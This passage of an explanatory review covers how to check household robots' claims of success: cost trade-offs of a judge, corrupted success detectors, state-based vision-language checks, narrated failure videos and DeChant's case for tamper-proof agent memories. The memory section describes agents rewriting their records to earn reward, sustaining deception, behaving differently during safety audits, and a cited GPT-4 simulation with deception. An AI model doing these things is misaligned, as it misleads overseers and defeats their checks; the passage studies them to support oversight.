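A person can also check the sink instead of using the judge. Suppose a trip to the sink takes one minute, the judge takes no time, and someone goes to look whenever the judge rejects a claim. For the 946 claims in the first example, people would make about 243 trips, and the judge would still accept 73 false claims.

| Time lost to each false claim that someone acts on | Trust every claim | Use the judge | Always look |
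|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 246 minutes | 316 minutes | 946 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1,230 minutes | 609 minutes | 946 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 14,760 minutes | 4,640 minutes | 946 minutes |

The judge is the best choice only when the harm from a false claim is equivalent to losing between about 1.4 and 9.6 minutes. Below that range it is quicker to trust the agent, and above it a person should always look. A false claim that leaves a mug on the counter may well fall below the range. A false report that the robot turned off the stove is far above it, so someone should take a direct measurement, such as the burner's temperature. The exact limits depend on the assumed numbers, but serious mistakes justify a direct check even with a fairly good judge.

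### When the robot acts on the verdict

The verdict often goes straight to the software that chooses the robot's next step, without anyone reading it. Hu and colleagues studied what happens when such a verdict is wrong. In their system, the planner sends a command like "put the banana in the bowl", and the VLA carries it out until a success detector marks the task as complete. The planner then sends the next command.

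The detector was a VLM with access to the simulator's contact data, to make it as accurate as possible. Its prompt defines success by contact. An object the robot has picked up must touch the gripper and not the table. An object it has put in a container must touch the container and not the gripper. Under this definition, a mug standing on the counter doesn't count as being in the sink, regardless of the robot's commands.

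They then corrupted the detector's output at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, testing false "done" signals separately from missed successes. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false "done" signals severely reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on to a new command before the robot had finished the old one. For example, if the robot hadn't yet picked up a mug, it would attempt the remaining steps with an empty gripper.

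Missed successes did only moderate harm, but the test may understate the harm. Each error was independent of the last, so even at a 50% error rate, the detector would miss a finished command four times in a row only one time in 16. A real detector that can't recognise the mug in one frame will probably fail on the next frame too, because the same tap is still blocking the view. The robot could then keep working on a finished command until time runs out.

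But repeated checks make a false "done" signal more likely. If a detector is wrong 10% of the time and checks five times before the robot has finished, the chance of at least one false signal is 41%. The planner in this study may have been able to recover from false signals because it got a new view of the scene each time and could repeat a command. Limiting the number of checks matters more for a system that can't go back to an earlier step.

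### Asking about states instead of actions

In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) built a system for simulated houses in which route-planning software drives the robot between places and a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls its arms. Before the robot drives away, a vision-language model (VLM) checks whether the arm work is finished. If the VLM wrongly confirms that it is, the robot leaves too early and later steps may fail as well.

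The VLM has to check a state, such as "the can is in the trash", rather than an action, such as "the robot placed the can". One image can show whether the can is in the trash, but checking the action requires working out what happened over time. For the mug, the question would be "Is the mug in the sink?"

The criterion's wording has to rule out states that already existed. If the trash held a can before the robot arrived, "a can is in the trash" would be true before the robot did anything. One of the paper's criteria requires two soda cans in the trash can, which avoids this problem as long as someone knows how many were there at the start. Questions about state also can't replace a check of the rinse, which may leave no visible trace.

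The system queries the VLM only when triggered by the gripper or arm, for example when the gripper lets go of something. When Choe and colleagues had it query every ten seconds instead, the average share of goal conditions met across 12 tasks fell from 29.0% to 15.5%. Some errors were false reports of success, including one where the VLM reported success because a trash can was in view, although the gripper hadn't closed yet. Others were missed successes, which left the VLA in control for too long.

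The comparison shows that the timing of the question matters. It doesn't show how much the wording matters, because every version used questions about states. Timing may not explain the whole effect, because in the illustrated example the ten-second check uses all three cameras, while the triggered check uses only the camera on the wrist that has just moved. An engineer could isolate the effect of wording by asking both kinds of question about the same saved images, half showing successes and half showing failures.

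### Narration that helps people find a failure

Summaries can also help people check a robot's work, even if nobody takes them on trust. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) with RONAR, which narrates a robot's work from its camera images, joint readings and task plan. Twenty-four people examined recordings of a real robot that had failed while putting a cup in a sink. For each recording, they had to work out when the robot failed and why.

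Each person used four displays, each with a different failure:

- the video alone
- the video with graphs of the sensor readings
- the video with selected frames and the robot's current step
- all of the third display, plus the narration

The order and the pairing of failures with displays varied so that no failure always came with the same display. People were most accurate with the narration, and they were faster with it than with the video alone. The sensor graphs didn't improve accuracy over plain video, so better evidence isn't enough if people can't interpret it.

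The people in this study always had the video and knew that the robot had failed. The narration helped them find the right moment, and they could check it against the video. The study didn't test whether narration helps someone who doesn't know if the robot failed, and a fluent but false account might make such a person less likely to check the video. The study also covered only one robot in one home, and most of the participants were young and highly educated. A follow-up would need a wider group of people and could include successful episodes and narrations with planted errors.

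The narration used other data besides camera images. In a separate test of automatic failure analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the full system located failures much better than a version with only images. With the settings they chose, however, the system kept only about 30 of the 1,018 frames in an average recording, and only 62% of failures had a selected frame within 1.5 seconds. A display of this kind should therefore link every sentence to its part of the full video, so that people can see what the selection left out.

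### Records that people can inspect and agents can't edit

All of these checks need a record that remains after the robot stops. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that agents' memories of what they did could provide one. Nobody can watch everything a robot does all day, so people will have to rely on stored accounts to find out what happened and why.

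DeChant proposes four principles for such memories:

- People should be able to interpret them, by reading a summary or by asking questions.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- They should be separable from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

The last principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its results by changing the record. If an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, changing "beside the sink" to "in the sink" could earn the same reward as moving the mug.

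Memory also creates risks. An agent that remembers both what it did and what it told people could keep up a more complicated deception. It might learn when safety audits usually happen and behave differently at those times. It could also use a memory in a way nobody expected. In one of DeChant's examples, a robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later enters the neighbour's flat for sugar, without understanding that the owner had asked first. A household robot's memories could also let one family member spy on the others.

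This argument is mostly about future systems and has little direct evidence behind it. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad for working through a current problem is quite different from a memory of past episodes, so the result only weakly supports the claim about memory.

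Two of the principles also conflict, as DeChant acknowledges. If users can delete memories, the record may be incomplete when somebody needs it. A family has good reasons to delete video of its kitchen, but a company could use the same function to remove evidence of an accident. One compromise would be to delete the content but keep a note of the deletion time and the period it covered.

Locking a robot's diary against edits also preserves its errors, such as "I put the mug in the sink" when the mug is on the counter. The robot should be able to add a dated correction without erasing the original entry, and the measurements and images should go into a separate file that the robot can't write to. Anyone who doubts an entry can then check it against that file.
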